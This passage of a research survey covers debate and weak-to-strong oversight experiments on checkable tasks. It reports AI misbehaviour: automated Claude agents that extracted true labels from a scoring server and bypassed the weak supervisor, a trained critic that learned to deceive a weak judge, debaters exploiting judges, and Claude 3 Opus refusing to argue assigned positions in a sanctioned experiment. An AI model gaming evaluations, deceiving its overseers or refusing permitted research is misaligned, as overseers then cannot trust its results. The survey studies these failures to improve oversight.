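4. The critic proposes a database with the three rows below.
5. The judge works out the answer by hand. There is one order, someone has paid for it, and its value is 100.
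6. The experimenter's software checks that the rows obey the schema, runs the query and shows the judge the result, which is 200.
7. The judge rejects the query, and the experimenter marks this verdict as correct.

| Table | Row |
|---|---|
| orders | Order 20, no customer account, total 100 |
| payments | Payment 200, for order 20, amount 60 |
| payments | Payment 201, for order 20, amount 40 |

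The order comes from a passer-by without an account, so the critic doesn't need to add a customer. The judge should work out the answer before seeing the query's output, because a confident explanation of why the answer is 200 might otherwise persuade the judge. The experimenter should also limit the number of rows, so that a dishonest critic can't propose a database so large that the judge would have to trust the critic's arithmetic.

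The experiment also needs debates about correct queries, in which the critic must argue for a false objection. If the model had used EXISTS to count each order once, the critic couldn't claim that the query returns 200 on these rows, because the software would show 100. The critic would do better to dispute the meaning of the question. It could propose an order for 100 with a single payment of 60, and argue that the manager wants to know how much money has come in. The software can't settle that dispute, so the judge would have to decide what "total value of all orders" means. To label the EXISTS query correct, the experimenter would need a proof that it is equivalent to the reference query.

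In the consultancy version, with no critic, the defending model could choose its own example, such as one order for 100 with one payment of 100. The query would return 100, matching the answer the judge worked out, and the judge would probably feel more confident in a wrong query.

Some errors would be harder for the critic to expose but not much harder for the judge to check. *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) gives the example of two queries that differ only in whether a group needs more than three rows or at least three. To expose the difference, the critic has to construct a group with exactly three rows that pass the query's filter, while the judge only has to count them.

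Experimenters should compare debate with a simpler method, similar to APEL's. A bounded refuter compares several queries written by the model and shows the judge a small database on which they return different results. If the judge does just as well with that database and no arguments, debate isn't needed for this kind of error. It might still help when all the model's queries share a mistake, or when the dispute is about what the question means.

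## What have debate experiments on checkable tasks found?

Debate has helped weak judges on some checkable tasks and made no difference on others. It has helped most when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, or when the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers.

### From hidden stories to visible problems

Early experiments used QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions from the first sandwiching trial. In 2022, researchers had people debate the answers for one or two turns, but the debates didn't make human judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recounts that debate beat consultancy in this setup.

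When a judge can't read the article behind a question, a debater can help just by quoting the sentence that answers it. A person overseeing a superhuman system may instead see the whole problem and still be unable to solve it. Kenton and colleagues tested both situations. In three of their nine tasks, only the debaters could read the article. In five others, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and the ninth task involved images.

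When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone. But all the judges did better still when they could simply read the article. On the five tasks with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge (the debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro) | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
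| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the middle two judges the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters.

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, where the model chooses its own answer, judges tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. Compared with open consultancy, judges in a debate were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen a wrong answer, but did slightly worse when it had chosen the right one. Debate is therefore more valuable when the stronger model is often wrong.

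Longer debates didn't help. Kenton and colleagues suspected that models have had little practice at judging debates and recommended trying human judges. People may well use debates better than models do, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* suggests.

### Non-programmers judging code

In 2024, a group at New York University tried to study a real gap in expertise instead of a hidden text. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, people who couldn't program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to choose the correct output. Some read a debate between two models, and others questioned a single consultant.

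The group ran two pilots, each with five judges and four questions. Judges were right in 8 out of 10 debates in each pilot. In consultancy, they were right in 10 out of 10 cases in the first pilot and 9 out of 10 in the second, which used harder functions.

The group dropped the project because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. For example, one function counts the sentences that begin with the word "I", so it returns 0 for the text "Hello world". A model assigned to defend the answer 1 could only appeal to the function's "abstract evaluative condition". Another model claimed that 14 is less than 5. Claude 3 Opus refused to take part if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone. It was more willing to defend wrong answers on harder functions, but the models defending right answers also made more mistakes on them.

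The postmortem doesn't count this as evidence against debate. If a dishonest consultant almost never fools the judge, there is little deception for debate to prevent. Anyone planning a debate experiment could therefore run consultancy first and continue only if dishonest consultants fool the judge fairly often.

### A bad result from bad tests

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results from debates in which models wrote their own answers. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. The most worrying result came from an early cleaned-up version of BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks. Two models each wrote a program and argued for it. The judge approved 90% of the wrong programs after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% after seeing only the programs.

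Elasky and Nakasako first blamed the judge, which seemed to assume that one of two confident debaters had to be right. In their later paper with Naman Goyal, they traced the problem to faulty tests and task descriptions. They found at least one flaw in 646 of the original benchmark's 1,140 tasks. One test passes only if a program leaves three files with the same name in one folder, which no file system allows. A sensible program gives the files different names and fails the test. If a debate persuades the judge that this program is correct, the experiment records a false acceptance, just as it would with a faulty reference query in SQL.

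Faulty tests are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Eight of the 16 conditions used ARC-AGI puzzles, which have exact answers, and debate won in only one of those eight. The models were also small. The judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B did not benefit from debate in the later study either.

### The May 2026 experiment

For the later study, Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 and the five pairs of models listed earlier. In each pair, the stronger model proposed an answer and the weaker one judged it. They compared four formats:

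| Format | What the judge sees besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer only | The proposed answer |
| Consultancy | The answer and two speeches defending it |
| Critic's opening | The answer, and a critic's opinion of it with reasons |
| Full debate | The answer, the critic's opinion, and two rounds of speeches from both sides |

The critic is another copy of the stronger model and may agree with the answer, so no model has to defend something it believes is false.

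Their main measure, macro-F1, prevents a judge from scoring well by approving nearly everything. It is the average of two scores, one for right answers and one for wrong answers:

- F1 for right answers = 2 × (right answers approved) / (2 × (right answers approved) + all mistakes)
- F1 for wrong answers = 2 × (wrong answers rejected) / (2 × (wrong answers rejected) + all mistakes)

Suppose that 75 of 100 answers are right. These two judges have the same accuracy, but only one of them ever catches a wrong answer:

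| Judge | Right answers approved | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75% | 0.43 |
| Checks answers | 60 of 75 | 15 of 25 | 75% | 0.69 |

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an account of the project that they updated in June, give the macro-F1 for each format:

| Task | Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
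|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1) for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points for those two.

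Most of the improvement came from fewer false acceptances. For the larger Qwen pair, they fell from 16.0% of all verdicts to 8.7%. About 26% of the programs were wrong, so the judge went from approving roughly three in five wrong programs to one in three. False acceptances fell by 10.0 percentage points for the Gemini pair and 9.2 for the Opus pair. False rejections changed by less than three points for all three pairs, so the judges weren't just becoming stricter.

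### How much depends on the prompt

About half of the larger Qwen pair's gain from debate came from the instructions to the judge. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defense as biased and to work through an example independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the consultancy score rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while the debate score rose less, to 0.847. The gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they consider the smaller figure more reliable.

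The original instructions may have encouraged the judge to invent bugs. In one debate, the proposer and the critic both correctly described how a program worked, but the judge rejected the program for writing to position −1 of a list, which in Python would overwrite the last item. The line just before the write prevents this.

A stronger judge also reduced the gain. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the same size as the debaters, debate's advantage was 3.3 points under the original prompt and 1.9 points under the simpler one. The 1.9-point advantage could be due to chance. But the simpler prompt lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores, so it isn't better for every model. Experimenters should try several prompts with each judge before crediting debate with an improvement.

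### One critique is enough

Rebuttals made no measurable difference for the three pairs that benefited from debate. The judge reached the same verdict with and without them on 94–99% of problems. Leaving them out also saves money. For the larger Qwen pair, a critic's opening and a verdict cost about 2 cents per problem, compared with 6 cents for a full debate.

Giving the judge a second independent consultant, another model that defends its own answer, didn't help either. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the larger Qwen pair showed no significant improvement and the smaller pair got worse.

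These results concern the judge's verdicts on finished answers. Rebuttals could still be useful in training, where a model might learn to anticipate them.

### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarizing it.

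In one example, the programming task is to build a tree of n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or to report that this is impossible. The total is smallest when every other node is attached directly to the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the others has one, so the total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The proposed program ruled out only totals below n. With three nodes, it would therefore try to build trees with totals of 3 and 4, although the minimum is 5.

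Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the problem's examples, added one trivial case and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge derived it independently, tried a three-node tree with a total that was too small, and found that the program failed.

In another debate, the critic found a real bug, but the judge ignored it. The proposed program prints 4 when its input, n, is 0, but the correct output is 1. The critic pointed out this case in its last speech, although it wrongly gave the program's output as 0. The gpt-oss-20B judge then wrote a table of test results in which it claimed that the program has a special rule for n = 0 and prints 1. The program has no such rule, but the judge approved it with a stated confidence of 99%.

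Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts to see how often judges did their own checking. In the three successful pairs, judges did their own checking for at least 78% of their correct verdicts in every format. The figure fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. No human has checked these reviews. Both conditions also failed for the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more.

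In all five pairs, the model was better at checking answers than at producing them, but two of the pairs didn't benefit, so this advantage isn't enough on its own.

The June update raises doubts about how much even the successful judges were checking. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this drop is expected, because critics tend to fail on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably often just endorsing the critic's verdict. In the May results, the successful judges' scores were within three points of the critic's own, so an experimenter could have got nearly the same labels from the critic alone. This works when the critic is honest, but a dishonest critic could easily exploit a judge that copies it.

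Critics can also make honest mistakes that are hard for a judge to detect. They objected to correct answers in 3.0–10.7% of the programming debates, but in only 0.8–1.7% of the puzzle debates. A false claim about a puzzle's rule usually conflicts with one of the example grids, whereas an incorrect account of what a program does can look convincing to a judge who can't run it. In one debate, the critic overlooked that the program reduces a counter after each step, concluded that it would print −1 instead of 3, and repeated the claim after the proposer pointed out the omission. Experimenters could prevent such disputes by letting the judge run the program, as in the SQL debate sketched earlier.

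### Adding mathematics

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of the May study because a correct final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. In a pilot, the task was to find the largest value of a ratio over a family of number sequences. The stronger model's solution relied on an unproved assumption that the best sequence falls by the same amount at each step. The critic accepted this assumption, and the final number was correct. An oracle that compares only the final number would reward the critic for approving the solution and penalize a more careful critic for objecting to the missing proof.

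The June update adds three sets of competition problems, still graded by their final answers. The researchers substantially corrected the labels of one set before using it.

| Stronger model / judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
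| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Consultancy, in which the model defends its answer to the judge, is a poor baseline here because all three judges did worse with it than after seeing the answer alone. Elasky and colleagues count debate as a success for the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair, where it beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points. Compared with the answer alone, a full debate improved only the larger Qwen pair's score, by 4.9 points. The choice of baseline matters less on programming and puzzles, where debate beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points for the three successful pairs.

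### Measuring the judge or the incentive to be honest

In comments on the update, Julian Michael, lead author of the 2023 study with hidden stories, objected that macro-F1 might favor debate. Judges score higher on it when they balance approvals and rejections, even if they are guessing. If half the answers are right, a judge who guesses at random scores 0.50 by approving half of them and 0.40 by approving 90%. Consultancy makes judges approve more often, so it could score lower for this reason alone.

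Elasky and colleagues replied that the effect is real but small. For the larger Qwen pair on programming, random judges with the same approval rates would differ by about 1 point, compared with the 14 points observed. Debate also improved plain accuracy, by 7.6 points for that pair and about 11 points for each of the two puzzle pairs. In mathematics, accuracy rose by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and 5.0 for the gpt-oss pair.

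Michael also objected that the critic has no reason to mislead the judge, which makes the protocol "just a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it isn't adversarial. Their results show that a judge can benefit from a second opinion, but don't test debate's central claim that an honest debater will beat a dishonest one.

Sudhir and colleagues argue, more fundamentally, that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. As their OpenTrust example showed, a judge can be accurate just by trusting a model that is usually right. Assigning the answers at random instead gives debate an unfair advantage over consultancy, because the judge in a debate always hears both sides. In either case, accuracy doesn't show whether a model would earn more reward by telling the truth.

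Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much more strongly the judge believes a model when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one. Experimenters therefore don't have to assume how often a future model will choose to lie. They can also include a judge who hears no arguments, in which case the model does best by defending whatever the judge already believes.

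Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 grade-school math problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They scored the results with squared errors instead of logarithms, so the largest possible difference is 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument for one side | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28–0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37–1.42 |

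Debate gave honesty a slightly larger advantage than having the judge decide alone, while consultancy removed most of that advantage. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that judges became easier to manipulate when they could question the consultant. The consultants also had a different prompt from the models that made a single argument, so the questioning may not be the only cause.

The trial was too small to show which protocol is best, and an average can hide rare disasters. Sudhir and colleagues suggest also reporting the worst case, because a single approved piece of malicious code could do great harm. The measure also requires models that can argue well for wrong answers, and the group at New York University couldn't find such models in 2024.

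### When a few checks mislead the judge

A small experiment in 2026 found that a judge was easier to fool when it could check some of the debaters' claims. The experiment used descriptions of three fictional worlds, written by Claude Opus 4.6, and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the description and each argued for one of the answers. The judge couldn't read the description, but could ask a fact-checker, another copy of the same model, whether the text supported a particular claim.

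| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B judge deceived | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| 8B judge deceived | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | Not tested |

Each percentage for up to five questions comes from 318 debates, so two questions increased the 70B judge's errors from 6 to 30. The last column is much less certain because it covers only 39 debates, and the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

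The 70B judge's new mistakes came mostly from the fact-checker. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text says the government paid but doesn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the correct answer was "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", which made the honest debater look wrong. The 8B judge more often asked about a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, and trusted that debater more when the fact-checker confirmed it.

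A better fact-checker, such as a database that runs queries exactly as written, would prevent the first problem. But a dishonest debater could still use the database to confirm something irrelevant, so the judge needs to understand which checks would settle the question.

### Training the debaters

All these experiments used existing models prompted to debate, but Irving and colleagues originally proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Training could teach models to find better arguments or to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Checkable tasks let experimenters tell which happened by scoring the trained models against the answer key.

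The evidence so far is mixed. In its review of this work, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues in which training models to win debates improved the judge's accuracy. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a weaker judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a strong model with a weak judge that never changes. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers didn't intend. The review describes this as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard RLAIF.

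In one set of training runs from 2026, a model improved at its task while its critic learned to deceive. Researchers trained copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, the other criticized it, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B acted as judge. For comparison, they also trained models with consultancy and with rewards taken directly from the answer key. The proportion of correct solutions rose in every run. As the researchers had expected, debate did better than consultancy and worse than the answer key.

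Meanwhile, the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer of the two debate formats, it began by agreeing with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The proposer kept improving anyway, apparently because the judge was still more likely to approve a better solution.

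The rules encouraged this behavior because the critic earned its reward by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it always spoke last. The researchers suggest penalizing critics for false objections or having both sides give their final statements simultaneously. They plotted only one run of each kind, and with a stronger judge, debate no longer clearly outperformed consultancy. But the runs show why experimenters should check verdicts as well as solutions, since without the answer key, the researchers could easily have mistaken a rising rejection rate for higher standards.

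### Rewinding a model instead of adding an opponent

Debate's theoretical guarantees assume that one debater is telling the truth. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol that doesn't need this assumption. It applies to large computations made up of many small judgments that the overseer could check individually. The model commits to an answer for every judgment, and the overseer checks a few at random. A separate part of the protocol checks that the judgments lead to the claimed result.

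A dishonest model could try to adjust its answers as it learns which ones the overseer is checking. To prevent this, the overseer saves a copy of the model's state and restores it before each question, so the model can't remember the others. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the overseer doesn't reset.

The protocol also requires the result to be robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a fraction ε of the small judgments change. A model defending a false result must therefore give false answers for more than that fraction. Each random check misses them with probability at most 1 − ε, and t checks all miss them with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If ε is 0.31, the chance that 77 checks all miss them is less than one in two trillion.

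Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on images of handwritten digits. A simple classifier guessed the digit from six pixels of an image at a time, and a majority vote over many such guesses decided the result. With 67 million guesses, the overseer typically had to check only about 80.

The answer is checkable because a computer can count all the votes. But the program defending the result was honest in every reported run, so the experiment measured how much work checking takes and didn't test whether a dishonest model could pass the check. The protection against dishonesty comes from the mathematical proof, which applies only to robust computations. Most programs and SQL queries aren't robust, because one wrong condition can change the result.

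## What have weak-to-strong training experiments on checkable tasks found?

Weak-to-strong training uses a weak model's verdicts to train a stronger model, rather than to judge a single answer as in debate, so the stronger model could learn to repeat mistakes its supervisor often makes. Experiments on checkable tasks have found that strong models usually end up more accurate than their supervisors, by a margin that depends heavily on the task, the data and the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes.

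### The design and its arithmetic

A typical experiment tests three models on fresh examples: a weak supervisor that learned from true labels, a strong student trained on the supervisor's labels, and a copy of the strong model trained on true labels, which sets the ceiling. The performance gap recovered compares their scores:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

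If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 15/20 = 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weak model, and a negative PGR means it does worse.

The ceiling and the test scores both depend on ground truth, so errors in the oracle affect both. Random errors in the test labels have little effect on PGR. If 10% of them are wrong, the three scores become 58%, 70% and 74%, and PGR is still 12/16 = 0.75. Errors in the ceiling model's training labels don't cancel out. If they lower the ceiling from 80% to 78%, PGR rises to 0.83 even though the student hasn't changed.

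Annotators' habits can instead lower PGR. Suppose the reference queries in a SQL benchmark often leave DISTINCT out of counts. The ceiling model learns this habit from the training labels and scores higher on the test because of it. A student that learns the habit less thoroughly from the weak supervisor's labels will seem further below the ceiling than it is.

### Language tasks and chess in 2023

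Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tried 22 language tasks, all converted to yes-or-no questions, and chess puzzles in which the model had to give the best first move. They also trained models to predict which of a chatbot's replies people would prefer. The ground truth for that task is a record of human ratings, which no machine can check.

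| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 for some pairs closer in size | Training a series of intermediate models |
| Human preferences | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | First training the student on the conversations, without the ratings |

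The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that reinforces the student's own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In the chess method, the weak model labels puzzles for a slightly larger model, which then labels puzzles for the next larger one. The method barely helped on the language tasks and didn't help on the preference task.

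For a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it in chess. One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that a large language model has already learned to recognize a positive review, so even poor labels can draw out that ability, whereas a chess move has to be worked out each time.

A supervisor might instead label only the examples it finds easy. Burns and colleagues tested the best case, in which all those labels are correct, by training models on easy chess puzzles. On the hardest puzzles, these models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. However, large models trained on easy language examples often did well on the full test set.

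The language results may overstate how well the method works because the models had probably read similar questions, with answers, during pretraining. In a separate experiment, the student was an image model pretrained without labels. Its supervisor, an older model called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.42. Weak supervision can therefore draw out abilities that a model didn't learn from labeled examples.

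These models are now several generations old, but later researchers have kept the design, and the gap has been hard to close. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students in earlier work still fell short of models trained on true labels, and treats the problem as identifying which weak labels to trust.

### Giving the supervisor a debate to read

Debate could improve the labels before the strong model learns from them. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model argue for opposite answers over three turns. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter supervisor on true labels, with the debate transcript attached to each example. In the full method, four supervisors each read a different debate about every example, and the strong model learned from their average prediction.

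| Accuracy (%) | Science questions | Yes-or-no reading questions | Commonsense reading | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, plain training | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, one supervisor with a debate | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, four supervisors with different debates | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
| Ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

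PGR rose from 0.44 to 0.76 on the science questions, and by 0.18 to 0.35 on the other tasks. These are large changes in PGR but small changes in accuracy, because the ceiling is only 2 to 4 points above the weak model. On the science questions, one point of accuracy changes PGR by 0.29. On human preferences, all scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the PGR of 0.70 there means very little.

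A single supervisor with a debate added at most 0.2 points of accuracy. Most of the gain came from using four supervisors, and the gain was much smaller when all four read the same debate. The variety of arguments therefore seems to matter, but Lang and colleagues don't report results for four supervisors who read no debate, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone. Their PGR is also measured from the unaided weak model, so it reflects both better labels and a student that improves on its labels.

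Replacing the debate with consultancy gave a PGR of 0.25 to 0.46. Debates longer than three turns didn't help, and accuracy tended to fall as the debaters lost track of the argument.

### When the data are unfamiliar

In these experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of examples it learned from, but people overseeing a very capable model may have to judge work unlike anything they have seen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of corruption, whereas the same pair of models had a PGR of about 0.6 on ordinary photographs.

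They also tested wildlife photographs from new cameras, medical images from new hospitals and satellite images from different periods, and the average PGR was 0.02. Their own method, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors that start from different random settings. The student first trains on examples that all the supervisors label the same way, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, without seeing any true labels. With three supervisors, the average PGR rose to 0.16, which leaves more than four-fifths of the gap.

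RAVEN relies on differences between supervisors, so it offers little protection against a mistake they all share. If every supervisor gives the same wrong label, the example passes the first filter.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned a misleading shortcut, such as identifying a bird by its background. They varied the proportion of pictures that broke the usual pattern, both in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labeled for the student. Their theory predicts that a student will improve on its supervisor if the two proportions match and the student sees enough examples. As the proportions move apart, the improvement shrinks and can disappear.

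In experiments on four image collections, when the supervisor had learned from unbalanced data, the student improved less if its own data was more balanced. One likely reason is that a balanced set contains more of the images the supervisor gets wrong. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

### Nine copies of Claude look for better methods

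Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described an attempt to automate the search for better weak-to-strong training methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The weak supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

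Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five more days. They worked for a total of about 800 hours, which cost roughly $18,000.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the agents never saw the test labels but could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. An agent that tries many versions and keeps the best will select some that were merely lucky on that test. One approach the agents found was to train many copies from different random starting points, keep the one with the best score and use it to train the next generation.

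Some agents went further and extracted true labels from the server. For the five examples they were least sure about, they changed one prediction at a time, and a rise in the score showed that the new prediction was right. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when agents were allowed around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Other shortcuts bypassed the weak supervisor. In mathematics, the task was to say whether a solution was correct, and one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. They also worked out which solutions probably came from the same model and whether that model's solutions were usually correct. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, but they detected and disqualified the entries.

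The code shortcut complicates the use of checkable tasks, because an agent that can check an answer by machine doesn't need a weak supervisor. For this reason, Wen and colleagues ran the search on chat preferences and reserved mathematics and code for testing the finished methods. In a SQL experiment, the agents would need to work without a database to run the queries on.

The finished methods worked unevenly on new data. The best one had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, where the student's initial guesses, which it relied on, were poor. In both tests, the researchers could adjust the methods' settings for the new data.

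Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using its production training system. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then combines the label with the strong model's own preference between the two replies. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat data. The researchers measured Sonnet 4's preferences only by asking for an immediate choice of A or B, and the preferences they found were too slight to correct many labels. A better way of asking might give a different result.

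In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed further training for an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The scores cover only those ten failures, and Sonnet 5 acted as a researcher with a score to improve, which is a different role from labeling examples it can't judge well.

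### Does the student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

The main objection to all these experiments is that a small model's mistakes may be unlike a person's. A strong model trained on a lot of human writing may be very good at predicting what a person would say. If people supervise it, it could learn to give the answer they would approve instead of the right one. Burns and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their strong models had no comparable practice at predicting what a small model would say, so the experiments may make the problem look easier than it is.

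Their students did copy some mistakes. They agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if they shared some of its errors. When the gap between the models was large, a student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires true labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones.

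Burns and colleagues then replaced the weak model's errors with the same number of artificial ones. When they changed labels at random, students learned to ignore the errors and became much more accurate than the labels. A student can't predict random errors, and most similar examples still have the right label. When they changed the labels of the longest questions instead, students learned the errors much faster, because length is an easy pattern.

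The most extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so the student could copy its supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence method.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains this mathematically for simple linear students scored by squared error. In the basic case, the student's error consists of the part of the truth it can't represent and the part of the supervisor's error it can. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

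They also prove that even unlimited unlabeled data can't always show whether a student will outperform its supervisor. They construct two cases with identical inputs and supervisor labels, yet a student trained on one supervisor's labels beats that supervisor in the first case and does worse in the second. Telling the cases apart requires some true labels. The proofs don't cover the full retraining of a language model, but they are consistent with the experimental finding that a supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't predict what the student will learn.

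*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that much of the gain from weak-to-strong training comes from knowledge that the student has and the supervisor lacks. When both models would make the same mistake on their own, neither can correct it.

### A proposed test with SQL

Experimenters could use SQL tasks to give a supervisor a known blind spot and count how often the student repeats the resulting errors. No published study appears to have done this. In the nearest work, *Synthesizing Text-to-SQL Data from Weak and Strong LLMs* (2024), weaker models supply wrong queries, but the stronger model learns to avoid those queries rather than learning from the weaker models' judgments.

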